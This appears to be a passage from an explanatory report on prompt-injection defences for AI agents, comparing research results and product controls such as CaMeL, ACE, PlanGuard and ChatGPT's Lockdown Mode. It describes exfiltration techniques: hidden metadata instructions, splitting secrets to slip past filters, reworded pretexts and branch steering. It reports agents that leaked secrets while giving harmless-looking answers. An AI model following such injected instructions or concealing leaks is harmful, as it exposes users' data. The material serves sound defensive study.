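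Isolation can also block security monitoring. A company's security software normally inspects the programs on each employee's computer, but it can't inspect what runs inside Cowork's VM. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Keeping credentials out of the VM does not protect the documents the agent has to work on. The loan estimate in PromptArmor's example was inside the VM because the user had asked Claude to analyse it.

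## A test of prompt-level and network-level controls: the Silent Egress experiment

Disclosed flaws in products such as Cowork and Antigravity make it hard to compare kinds of control, because each product combines several. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (*Silent Egress*, February 2026) ran one attack repeatedly against a small test agent and changed only the defence. They judged each run by the agent's network traffic, regardless of its final answer.

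### How a preview brings instructions in

Many assistants fetch a page as soon as its address appears in a chat, then add its title, description and some of its text to the model's context. The description comes from metadata that site owners write for search engines and link previews. Browsers don't display it on the page, so an instruction there can reach the model without the user seeing it. The Telegram and Teams previews involved a different risk, because the outgoing request leaked the data.

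Such instructions already exist on real pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays. Page metadata contained 221, including eight in titles and many in fields meant for link previews. The main purposes were to disrupt AI readers, promote a site, protect its content or expose bots, so the findings are not evidence of widespread data theft.

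### The set-up

The eBay agent ran locally on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. It had a tool for requesting web addresses, and its context included a made-up secret in plain view. The developer's instructions covered only how to call the tool, and the user always asked for a summary of the page. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine technical step, to send the secret to a server run by the researchers.

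The researchers put the instruction in a page's title, metadata, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the researchers' server, so an entry in the server's log was a reliable sign that the attack had worked.

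Lan and colleagues are most concerned about pages that the user never asked the agent to read, such as an article mentioned in passing. Their test doesn't quite cover this case, because the user always asked for a summary of the page.

### What the traffic showed

The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The paper's headline probability of 0.89 matches the redirect runs alone. The position of the instruction made little difference. When the agent opened the page directly and had to send the whole secret at once, the attack worked in all 30 runs each for the title, body and link text, and in 29 of 30 for the metadata.

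In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless. The paper concludes that safety checks on the output would have missed them, though it doesn't describe running any particular checker. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a filter that reads only an accurate summary would find no sign of the attack. Stronger models can fail in the same way. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted as successful only if the model's reply also concealed it.

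### Splitting the secret

A filter on outgoing requests may look for a known secret, or for a string so long and random that it is probably a key. An agent could get a 20-character key past both checks by sending it in four separate requests, five characters at a time, for the attacker's server to rejoin. No single request contains the whole key, and each piece could pass for an ordinary tracking code.

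To measure this, Lan and colleagues counted the runs in which the first request contained sensitive data. The share fell from 96.7% when the agent sent the secret whole to 26.3% when it split the secret, a relative fall of 73%. Part of the fall occurred because the small model often lost track of the longer instructions and contacted the server in only 77% of the split runs, compared with 99% of the others. Among the runs that reached the server, the share fell from about 98% to 34%, so most of the effect remains.

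The paper gives 15.8% for the first three requests together, which is lower than its figure for the first request alone. By the paper's own definition of the measure, that can't happen, because a run that counts for the first request also counts for the first three. The paper also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrived, but gives no figure for it, so it is unclear how often an attacker would have recovered the whole secret.

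A defence against splitting has to consider requests together. Lan and colleagues suggest correlating them and limiting their number per session. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, instead describes a limit on the total data revealed, though it does not yet enforce it. One agent holds the private files but has no network access. It can only send a message of *k* bytes to a second agent, which has network access but no private files. If that message is the only connection between the two, the second agent's requests can reveal at most *k* bytes about the files, however many it makes. This protects a large codebase much better than a password, since a 20-character password fits in 20 bytes.

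### Which defences stopped the leak

The researchers then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, in which the agent opened the page directly, the instruction was in the page body, and the secret was sent whole. Each row of the table covers 30 runs. The researchers did not measure how the defences affected normal use, so the drawbacks listed are inferences from how each rule works.

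| Layer | Defence | Model attempted a leak | Request got out | Likely cost to normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 100% | 100% | None |
| Prompt | Order to treat web content only as data | 66.7% | 66.7% | Little |
| Prompt | Tags marking outside content as untrusted | 100% | 100% | Little |
| Prompt | Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% | Little |
| Network | Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% | Blocks every unlisted site |
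| Network | "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% | Blocks honest sites that match its patterns |
| Content inspection | Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% | Blocks addresses containing words such as "token" |
| Content inspection | Entropy filter, which looks for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% | Blocks some download links with long codes |
| All | Every defence above | 0% | 0% | All of these costs |

The instruction in the system prompt helped somewhat. Adding the tags prevented only three more leaks in 30 runs, too few to show that the tags helped.

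The allowlist gave the clearest result. The model followed the attacker's instructions and tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the allowlist blocked every request. This outcome was certain in advance because the researchers chose a destination that was not on the list. They did not test whether data could leak through a permitted host that forwards it, as happened in EchoLeak.

The other zeros are less convincing. These runs contained no redirects for "redirect detection" to detect. The control is a blocklist of numerical addresses, certain domain endings and suspicious words in the path. One of those words is "collect", which appears in the test server's address in the paper's examples. An attacker with an ordinary domain could avoid the blocklist by choosing another word.

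The two content filters act only after the model has written a request, so they shouldn't affect how often it attempts one, but the attempt rate fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when the entropy filter is active, but their set-up would not have given the model any information about the filter. The filter's threshold is 4.0 bits per character, and the sample key printed in the paper has about 3.85, so the filter would have let it through. Until somebody repeats these runs, it seems best to disregard both filters' results.

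The paper recommends two system-layer controls that it did not test: tracking which text influenced each tool call and keeping web content from triggering network tools.

### The Framing Gap: the same leak in different words

Lan and colleagues used simple, explicit instructions, while *The Framing Gap*, the August preprint that compared ChatGPT with the underlying API model, varied the wording. Its agent also held a made-up secret but was told to send it only to one trusted host. The agent took a single action, which the tools recorded but did not carry out. An attack counted as successful if the agent leaked the secret after reading the hostile page but not after a clean one.

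Ten types of openly worded attack failed every time against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers then wrote versions of the page in which the secret looked like a routine technical field. These attacks succeeded in 40% of runs overall, and two of the pages worked in every run. Five paraphrases of one successful page had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five would have about a 96% chance of at least one success.

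Inventing a new pretext was much harder. Thirteen pretexts written from scratch failed in all 130 runs. Some of the same ideas worked in up to 60% of runs once the researchers put them into a page that was already effective, so a working page is very useful to an attacker.

The wording problem also affects attempts to train models to resist these attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that retrained another small model on successful attacks. The version trained on 7,132 attacks failed up to 19 of 40 deliberately difficult tests, while the one trained on 4,282 attacks from a different tool failed at most 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks reworded many times.

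*The Framing Gap* tested several defences on reworded attacks:

| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rule that lists forbidden behaviours | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| The same rule plus the words "in any form" | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
| Separate input channel for web content | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
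| Filter for the literal secret, tested mostly on encoded versions | GPT-4o | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Filter that also decodes expected encodings | GPT-4o | 56.7% | 0% |
| The same filter against encodings it wasn't written for | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Destination allowlist | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

The increases in the table are only weak evidence that a defence made matters worse. Each figure comes from a single run, and two runs of the same configuration gave 31.9% and 40%. The increases are larger than that gap, but one pair of runs gives little indication of how much results vary. SecAlign was working properly, since it blocked all 20 attempts at a standard injection of the kind it is meant for, but its protection didn't extend to the injections in this experiment.

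Prompt-level protection did better here than in the eBay test, but it depended on three words. A separate model that only had to judge whether a page contained such an instruction flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones, although the researchers had told it exactly which behaviours to look for.

The last two defences don't depend on recognising the attack. The allowlist checks only the destination, so it would also block a secret sent in pieces, because every piece would go to the same forbidden host. The other defence uses a planner that writes the tool call without seeing the page and a reader that summarises the page without access to the secret. With this design, nine of ten summaries of clean pages were still useful, but the task was an easy one for it because the planner didn't need to know what the page said.

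### What transfers to current agents

Both studies tested qwen2.5:7b. Openly worded attacks succeeded in 10% of runs in *The Framing Gap*, while the eBay agent contacted the attacker's server in 99% of the runs in which it was told to send the whole secret. The prompts, the attack wording and the instructions about secrecy all differed, so the cause is uncertain, but the eBay figure clearly reflects the set-up as much as the model. When Khodayari and colleagues gave small models real pages to summarise, the models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for closed commercial models.

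Lan and colleagues argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Results for the leading models now suggest the opposite. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's benchmark figures, in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

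Current models vary widely, however. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan found that the rate of success within 15 attacks was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against an open model from Nvidia. A company that hosts its own open model may therefore be closer to the eBay result than to Anthropic's.

The comparison of layers depends much less on the model, because an allowlist blocks an unlisted host no matter how often the model tries to contact it. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives a similar reason for using fixed rules outside the model to restrict which addresses Gemini can open, namely that no detector catches every injection.

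*The Framing Gap* limits its allowlist result to tasks with a closed set of destinations, but neither study measured how many real tasks meet this condition.

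## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read: CaMeL and its successors

An allowlist limits where an agent can send data, but not what it does at the permitted destinations. Task-plan gating limits the agent's actions by refusing any tool call outside a plan made before the agent reads untrusted content. The separate planner and reader in *The Framing Gap* worked roughly this way, but that planner didn't need to know what the page said. Many office tasks need more, because the next action has to use a value from the untrusted file.

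### An invoice, a total and an accountant

Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF, and the user asks an agent to read it and email the total to the accountant at `accounts@firm.example`. A planner that has seen only this request can write the whole plan:

1. Read the attached file.
2. Send one email to `accounts@firm.example`, with the total as its text.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement plan-then-execute. The list of calls is final, although some values stay blank until the agent has read the file. Hidden instructions in the invoice may lead the model to try to open a link containing the firm's client names. The software refuses the call however the instructions are worded, because no step in the plan opens links.

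The plan protects control flow (the sequence of steps) but not data flow (the values that pass from one step to the next). In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant reads the day's calendar and emails it to the user's boss. An injected instruction in a calendar entry can't add another call, but it can completely rewrite the text of the email. The invoice can likewise make the agent report a false total.

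A dishonest supplier could also print the wrong total in plain sight, and a human bookkeeper would copy it too. The agent adds more risk if the user asks it to email "the accountant named on the invoice", because whoever wrote the file then chooses who gets the email. If the email includes something confidential, such as the month's other invoices, the attacker receives it through a call that the plan permits.

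The software can restrict what goes into a blank. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a set of files for the month's invoices and emails the information to the accounting department. A separate model without tools examines each file and may answer only yes or no, so at most a hostile file is wrongly counted as an invoice. In the running example, the software could accept only a number from the model that reads the invoice. The number may be wrong, but it can't contain a web address or an instruction. Restricting the format works less well for the recipient, since an attacker's email address has the same format as the accountant's.

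### CaMeL and the source of each value

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. It puts its answers into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. For example, the quarantined model could extract the total from an invoice into `$total`, and the privileged model could email `$total` to the accountant without seeing the invoice.

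*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in Willison's own design. In their example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to read the meeting notes to find Bob's address. An instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model then sends the document there without detecting the substitution.

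CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, addresses this. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the accountant's address is on the invoice, the program would look roughly like this:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
total = query_quarantined_llm(
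    "Find the total in [invoice]", output_schema=float)
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the accountant's address in [invoice]",
    output_schema=EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Invoice total", body=total)
```

CaMeL runs this program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with where it came from. The tags can also record who may read the value. CaMeL calls them capabilities, a looser use of the word than Hardy's. A stranger wrote the invoice, so the interpreter treats `total` and `address` as untrusted too. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. If the policy requires a trusted recipient for `send_email`, CaMeL stops at the last line and asks the user, unless the policy already lists that address as trusted. If the user had typed the address into the request, CaMeL would send the email without asking.

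Checks of this kind belong to information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule for combining labels. If a value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that covers both. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and a mixture of public and secret data is secret. According to Kolluri and colleagues, two policies are enough for most practical cases. One permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it rested on trusted data. The other permits sending data only if every recipient has the right to read it.

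Neither policy detects a false total. The total is untrusted, but the user asked to have it emailed, so a rule that blocked the email would also block it when the total is correct.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with injected instructions in the data. The CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves" it and gives strong guarantees against unintended actions and exfiltration. Willison had not seen such guarantees claimed for any other defence. He also likes that CaMeL doesn't rely on more AI to detect attacks, since an attacker will look for whatever a 99% accurate detector misses.

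These guarantees reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Kolluri and colleagues cite a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo for systems of this type, based on the papers on CaMeL and FIDES, a related design. But they consider the usual comparison unfair because the protected agent gets no human help when a policy blocks a call, while the unprotected agent makes every call freely. In a real product, a person would have to approve many of those calls.

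CaMeL's developers say that prompt injection is not fully solved, because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system, so he is nervous about any design that makes end users think about policies. His worry seems right, because CaMeL catches the changed recipient only if somebody has written the rule about recipients, and a small firm with one bookkeeper probably won't write one. Willison hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults.

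### ACE: checking the plan before anything runs

Kolluri and colleagues note that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES assume the tools themselves are trustworthy. *ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, drops that assumption. It considers a user who installs third-party apps, where a malicious app can supply a false description as well as false output.

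They demonstrated the problem on IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each app separately. A user asked for a taxi fare from two apps. One app's description contained an order to leave out its rival, the planner obeyed, and the user saw only one fare. ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) prevents this by hiding the installed apps from the planner:

1. The abstract planner sees only the user's request and, if needed, trusted background information. It invents the apps it would like to have, such as a document reader and an email sender, and writes a plan with them in restricted Python.
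2. Another model matches these imaginary apps with installed ones. It judges each pair separately, so one app's description can't affect a rival's chances.
3. Before anything runs, ordinary software traces how data would move through the plan, and rejects the plan if an app would receive data it has no clearance for.
4. Each app runs in its own container with only the permissions and data it needs.

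In the paper's example, a plan loads bank details and passes them to an email app that is cleared only for personal data. ACE rejects the plan before opening the bank details, whereas CaMeL checks each call as the program reaches it, when earlier steps may already have taken effect. But the clearance seems too coarse for the invoice task. The user would have to clear the email app for financial data, and the check would then accept an email to a stranger as well as one to the accountant.

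Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which text returned by one tool tries to make the agent call an attacker's tool. No attacker tool ran in any of the 1,054 cases, and the right app ran in 60% to 85% of them, depending on the models. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, an attacker's app ran in 3 of 2,000 trials. The researchers don't count these as violations because the app suited the user's request and the planner had not followed an injection. That is fair for this test, but the user would still have run a malicious app.

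These scores measure only which apps ran, not the values they returned, so a false total would count as a success. In the repeated taxi test, the hostile app returned a sentence where the plan expected a number, so ACE showed a type error for that app alongside the rival's correct fare. If the hostile app had returned a plausible but false number, ACE would have displayed it.

A third benchmark measured how often ACE got correct results in realistic multi-step tool use. ACE solved 80% to 100% of the typing tasks and 67% to 86% of the questions that required looking things up in a database. On average, a request took 11 to 48 seconds and cost 1 to 55 US cents, depending on the task and the models. Li and colleagues do not formally prove that the data check is sound, because Python is too complicated for that.

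### PlanGuard: letting a model judge the deviations

CaMeL and ACE replace the usual agent. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, leave it in place and check each of its tool calls against a plan. The agent reads untrusted content as before. A separate planner sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists the expected calls with their values. PlanGuard then applies three rules:

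- If a call matches one on the list exactly, it goes ahead.
- If the tool isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the values differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless.

The judge is there because models rarely write the same value the same way twice. The planner might write `last_week` and the agent `lastweek`, and an exact comparison would reject the agent's value.

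Gong and Deng also used InjecAgent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. They told the agent to carry out any command in a tool's output, so that the model's resistance to injection wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. The fixed rules alone also stopped every attack, but wrongly blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the judge reduced those rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

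In this test, the fixed rules therefore provided the security, and the judge improved usability. Most InjecAgent attacks aim to make the agent call a tool that the user's task doesn't need, so the result is only weak evidence about the harder case, where the agent calls the right tool with a wrong value. The judge also reads the agent's reasoning, which hostile text may have influenced. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to fit a persuasive message into a date or amount field, but an email body has plenty of room for one.

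The PlanGuard paper acknowledges that its check on values fails for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", because the planner has no access to the bill. The invoice task has the same problem. PlanGuard can determine that the agent should send an email, but neither the planner nor the judge has the correct total, or the right recipient if the address comes from the file. CaMeL would at least flag that the address came from an untrusted source.

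### Relative security: comparison with an agent that never obeys

Benchmarks can only show that particular attacks failed. A proof could cover all attacks, but it needs a definition of a leak. The obvious definition, that a leak occurs whenever something an outsider receives depends on private data, is too strict. It would forbid an assistant from answering meeting requests with the user's free times, even when the user wants it to.

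Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but its model never obeys untrusted content. Take two runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, in which the user's secrets differ. They leak if

Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂),

where Act is what the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker sees. The attacker did the same thing both times and saw different results, so the results reveal something about the secrets. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every difference between secrets that the real agent leaks, possibly in response to another message.

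If an injected instruction makes the meeting assistant send the user's calendar, the agent still counts as secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. The agent fails if the instruction also makes it send a password-reset code, which the reference would never send.

Dongol points out a gap in the definition. Suppose the plan lets an outsider submit one guess at a secret and replies "right" or "wrong". For any two possible secrets, some guess would tell them apart, so an injection that sends the whole secret also counts as secure. A stricter version closes the gap by fixing the reference's guess without regard to the secret.

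The paper's main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the fence covers every tool an injected instruction could call, and nothing restores those tools later, the agent is relatively secure under any plan. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. For the invoice task, the fence would have to withdraw email as soon as the agent opens the PDF, so the accountant would never get the total. Under the paper's definition, this isn't a fault, since the reference can't send the email either.

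Dongol also analysed 25 small example agents, with these results among others:

| Control | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending withdrawn before the first untrusted read | Secure | No injected message can go out |
| Sending withdrawn just after that read | Leaks | An injected message can go out in between |
| User approves use of the email tool | Leaks | An injected message can use up the approval |
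| User approves the exact email | Secure if the attacker can't see timing | Only the approved text can go out |
| CaMeL-style tags | Secure | The check also refuses the honest reply |
| The same tags, but the plan branches on an untrusted answer | Leaks | The choice of branch reveals private data |
| Markers around untrusted text | Leaks | The worst-case model ignores them |

CaMeL's tags block the legitimate reply because the recipient in this test is the possible attacker. A real policy could list the accountant as a permitted reader. The leak through branches is more worrying. Suppose the plan sends "1" if the quarantined model answers yes and "0" if it answers no. Neither message contains private data, so both pass the check, but an injected instruction can make the answer depend on a secret. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this leak, which Dongol leaves for future work. ACE's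 check before execution covers such branches, but without a formal proof.

The proofs cover only leaks, not harms such as a false total or a deleted file. They also assume that every tool call and every read of untrusted content passes through the checking software, which Vercel's Prodia component would have broken. The operator has to check the agent again whenever permissions change, even if the change only removes one. For example, if a plan openly sends a secret to somebody and an injection sends the same secret by another route, the agent counts as secure. If the operator then withdraws the planned route, the injected one becomes a leak.

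### Chrome's agent: limiting sites instead of steps

A browser agent might need dozens of clicks for one task, so a plan that lists them all is difficult to write. Google chose a looser limit for the Gemini agent in Chrome. The post *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 8 December 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task but don't fix its steps there.

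The design gives each session a set of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a set of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't show that frame to the model. Unlike a fixed plan, the sets can grow during the task. The agent can propose new origins, and a gating function that has not seen any untrusted web content decides whether they are relevant.

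Suppose the user opens the invoice in webmail and asks Chrome's agent to forward the total to the accountant. Hidden text may tell the agent to visit the attacker's site, but the gating function receives only the user's task, and nothing in that task justifies approving the site. However, the agent needs write access to the webmail site, which lets it email anyone. An origin set doesn't distinguish the accountant's address from the attacker's, just as a domain allowlist didn't distinguish between Anthropic accounts.

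Chrome has other checks for this. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about proposed actions and rejects those that don't serve the user's goal. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired it, but the critic is closer to PlanGuard's judge because it relies on judgment and doesn't track where values came from. When the model writes an address itself, Chrome allows only known public ones, much as ChatGPT does. The agent also tries to get the user's permission before sending a message or completing a purchase.

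The initial version tracked only the read-writable set, so it didn't yet limit which sites the agent could read. Parker says Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. He gives no figures for attacks stopped or tasks lost, so Chrome's protection can't be compared with that of the research designs.

### Tasks whose next step depends on the page

The main objection to fixed plans is that an agent often can't know what to do until it has read the page. For example, an agent that books a restaurant table has to see which times are free. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks lack these context-dependent tasks. The problem is worst for agents that operate a screen, because they normally look at a new screenshot before every click.

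Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, argue that screens vary a lot but workflows are fairly predictable. Their planner therefore writes one large plan in advance, with branches for what might happen. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another call checks that description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible". The check can return only true or false, and the result selects one of the branches the planner has already written.

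These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, and some smaller open models improved by up to 19%. The researchers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is generous when there are several, because a user would have to know which one had worked. Losing over two-fifths of the performance is a lot for a product, but the results disprove the claim that such planning is impossible.

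An attacker can still choose which of the plan's branches the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering and demonstrated it with an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. The plan had a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies don't prevent this because a click has only screen coordinates, with nothing like the recipient of `send_email` for software to check. The researchers tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking an independent model. They also built attacks against both, and expect any such defence to remain probabilistic.

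Another answer is to replan during the task. In FIDES, the planner chooses one action at a time, and untrusted results are hidden from it by default. The planner can read a result if it needs to, but its context then counts as untrusted and certain actions require approval. This resembles the privilege-dropping rule that David C cites. For example, an agent could open an attachment to check whether it is an invoice or a reminder, but would then need approval to send the email.

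Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to narrow the agent's tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees with current language models, so they look for useful agents that can. The most restricted kind only chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as showing a customer their last order, and never sees the results. A firm that processes hundreds of invoices could use an agent that reads only the totals and writes only to one accountant. A narrow agent seems the best option for repetitive work, but it lacks the flexibility that makes people want a general assistant.

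Kolluri and colleagues accept that policies can't decide every case and try to reduce how often the agent has to ask a person. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the relevant policies, so the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once. For example, if an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email instead of approving each action.

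The metric is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human decisions per task. On AgentDojo, with no human decisions allowed (*k* = 0), PRUDENTIA's completion rate was up to 9% higher than that of FIDES, and overall it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, PRUDENTIA needed no human decisions, but no task there requires the agent to plan from untrusted data.

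Endorsement saves effort because it makes the whole email trusted, including any part the user can't see. A user who endorsed a file like the Notion PDF would give its hidden instruction the same authority as their own request. Before a user endorses anything, the interface should show the exact text the model will receive, since the user may have seen only the formatted page.

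## Switching capabilities off by account and subscription: ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

CaMeL and its successors set an agent's permissions separately for each request. Subscription-plan gating is much cruder because it sets them once per account, for every task. It needs no policy about invoice recipients and no planner that can predict the next step, so it is far easier to build into a product.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, uses this kind of gate for security. It removes most of the ways ChatGPT can contact the outside world. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as deterministic, meaning that ordinary software withholds the tools and text in a hostile page cannot restore them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, likes this property, which he also liked in CaMeL.

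### What the mode switches off

The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists six restrictions. The outbound paths in the table follow from how each feature works.

| Restriction | Outbound path it closes | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing only of cached pages | A live page request with private data in its address | Reading stored copies |
| No images from the web | The request that an application sends to load an image | Uploading and generating images |
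| No deep research | The many page visits of a long research run | Searching cached content |
| No agent mode | Clicks and form entries on live websites | Ordinary chat |
| No network access for Canvas code | Connections made by a program that ChatGPT wrote | Canvas code that runs offline |
| No file downloads for analysis | The download request, whose address can carry data | Analysing files the user uploads |

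With cached browsing in Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads copies of pages that OpenAI already holds. OpenAI says no live browsing request leaves its network, so an attacker's server can't log which page the agent opens. This is stricter than ChatGPT's normal link check, which still lets an attacker learn something from the indexed pages the agent chooses. But search results may be old or missing, so someone who needs this morning's exchange rate has to look it up in an ordinary browser.

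Canvas code normally gets network access only if the user approves it. Lockdown Mode removes that option, which seems wise because people rarely refuse such requests.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful in Lockdown Mode. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledges the tradeoff in a post that Willison quotes, but thinks it is worthwhile for people who face more risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

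### What it leaves open

Lockdown Mode targets data exfiltration, the last step of an attack. Instructions injected through cached pages or uploaded files can still reach the model and distort its answers, for example by making it report a false invoice total.

The mode doesn't change memory, conversation sharing or the use of chats for training either. Memory is the most worrying of these, because Radware's ZombieAgent attack planted its instruction there. Users of personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so an instruction saved to memory in a restricted chat could in principle take effect in an unrestricted one. This option is useful for tasks such as researching a holiday, but ChatGPT may still use its memories of the user, so the unrestricted chat can contain private data even if the user uploads nothing.

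Lockdown Mode doesn't change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers control that access on a separate settings screen, with an on-off switch, a domain allowlist and a choice of permitted HTTP methods. A developer who turns on Lockdown Mode before working on confidential code might wrongly assume that it covers Codex too.

The Codex screen also has an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI introduced together with Lockdown Mode and uses for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. The label on the Codex screen comes with an explanation of what network access changes, what risks it adds and when it is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it considers the risk low enough for general use. The label may help someone decide whether to turn on a feature, but it doesn't restrict what an injected instruction can do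 with that feature afterwards.

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode stops every leak, and it warns that data may still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) did not test Lockdown Mode, but it describes one unforeseen path. ChatGPT's code environment leaked data through DNS lookups until OpenAI fixed the problem on 20 February 2026.

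### Apps in personal accounts and managed workspaces

Connected apps, such as Gmail or Google Drive, are probably the largest remaining security gap. Lockdown Mode treats them differently depending on the type of account.

On personal and self-serve ChatGPT Business accounts, Lockdown Mode itself blocks apps' live access to outside services and their write actions (those that change something) "when those actions conflict with its security protections". That qualification is vague, but the rule in June was clearer. Apps could use data OpenAI had already synced, but the mode blocked live access and write actions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* now says Google Drive syncing has ended, so a Business user in Lockdown Mode may have to upload Drive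 files by hand.

Larger organisations use managed workspaces, where Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app. A workspace owner creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it, and administrators choose which apps and actions those people can use. OpenAI left this choice to administrators because some critical work relies on apps. An executive in a managed workspace may therefore have more outbound paths open in Lockdown Mode than a free user.

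The roles belong to a system called role-based access control, in which permissions depend on a person's role. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that permissions from ordinary roles add up. If one role turns web search off and another turns it on, the member can search. An organisation could therefore put its executives in a restrictive group and lose the restriction when someone adds them to a second group for an unrelated reason. A Lockdown Mode role prevents this because its restrictions override the other roles. In short, a member can use a feature if

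(the plan and seat include it) AND (at least one ordinary role grants it) AND (no Lockdown Mode role restricts it).

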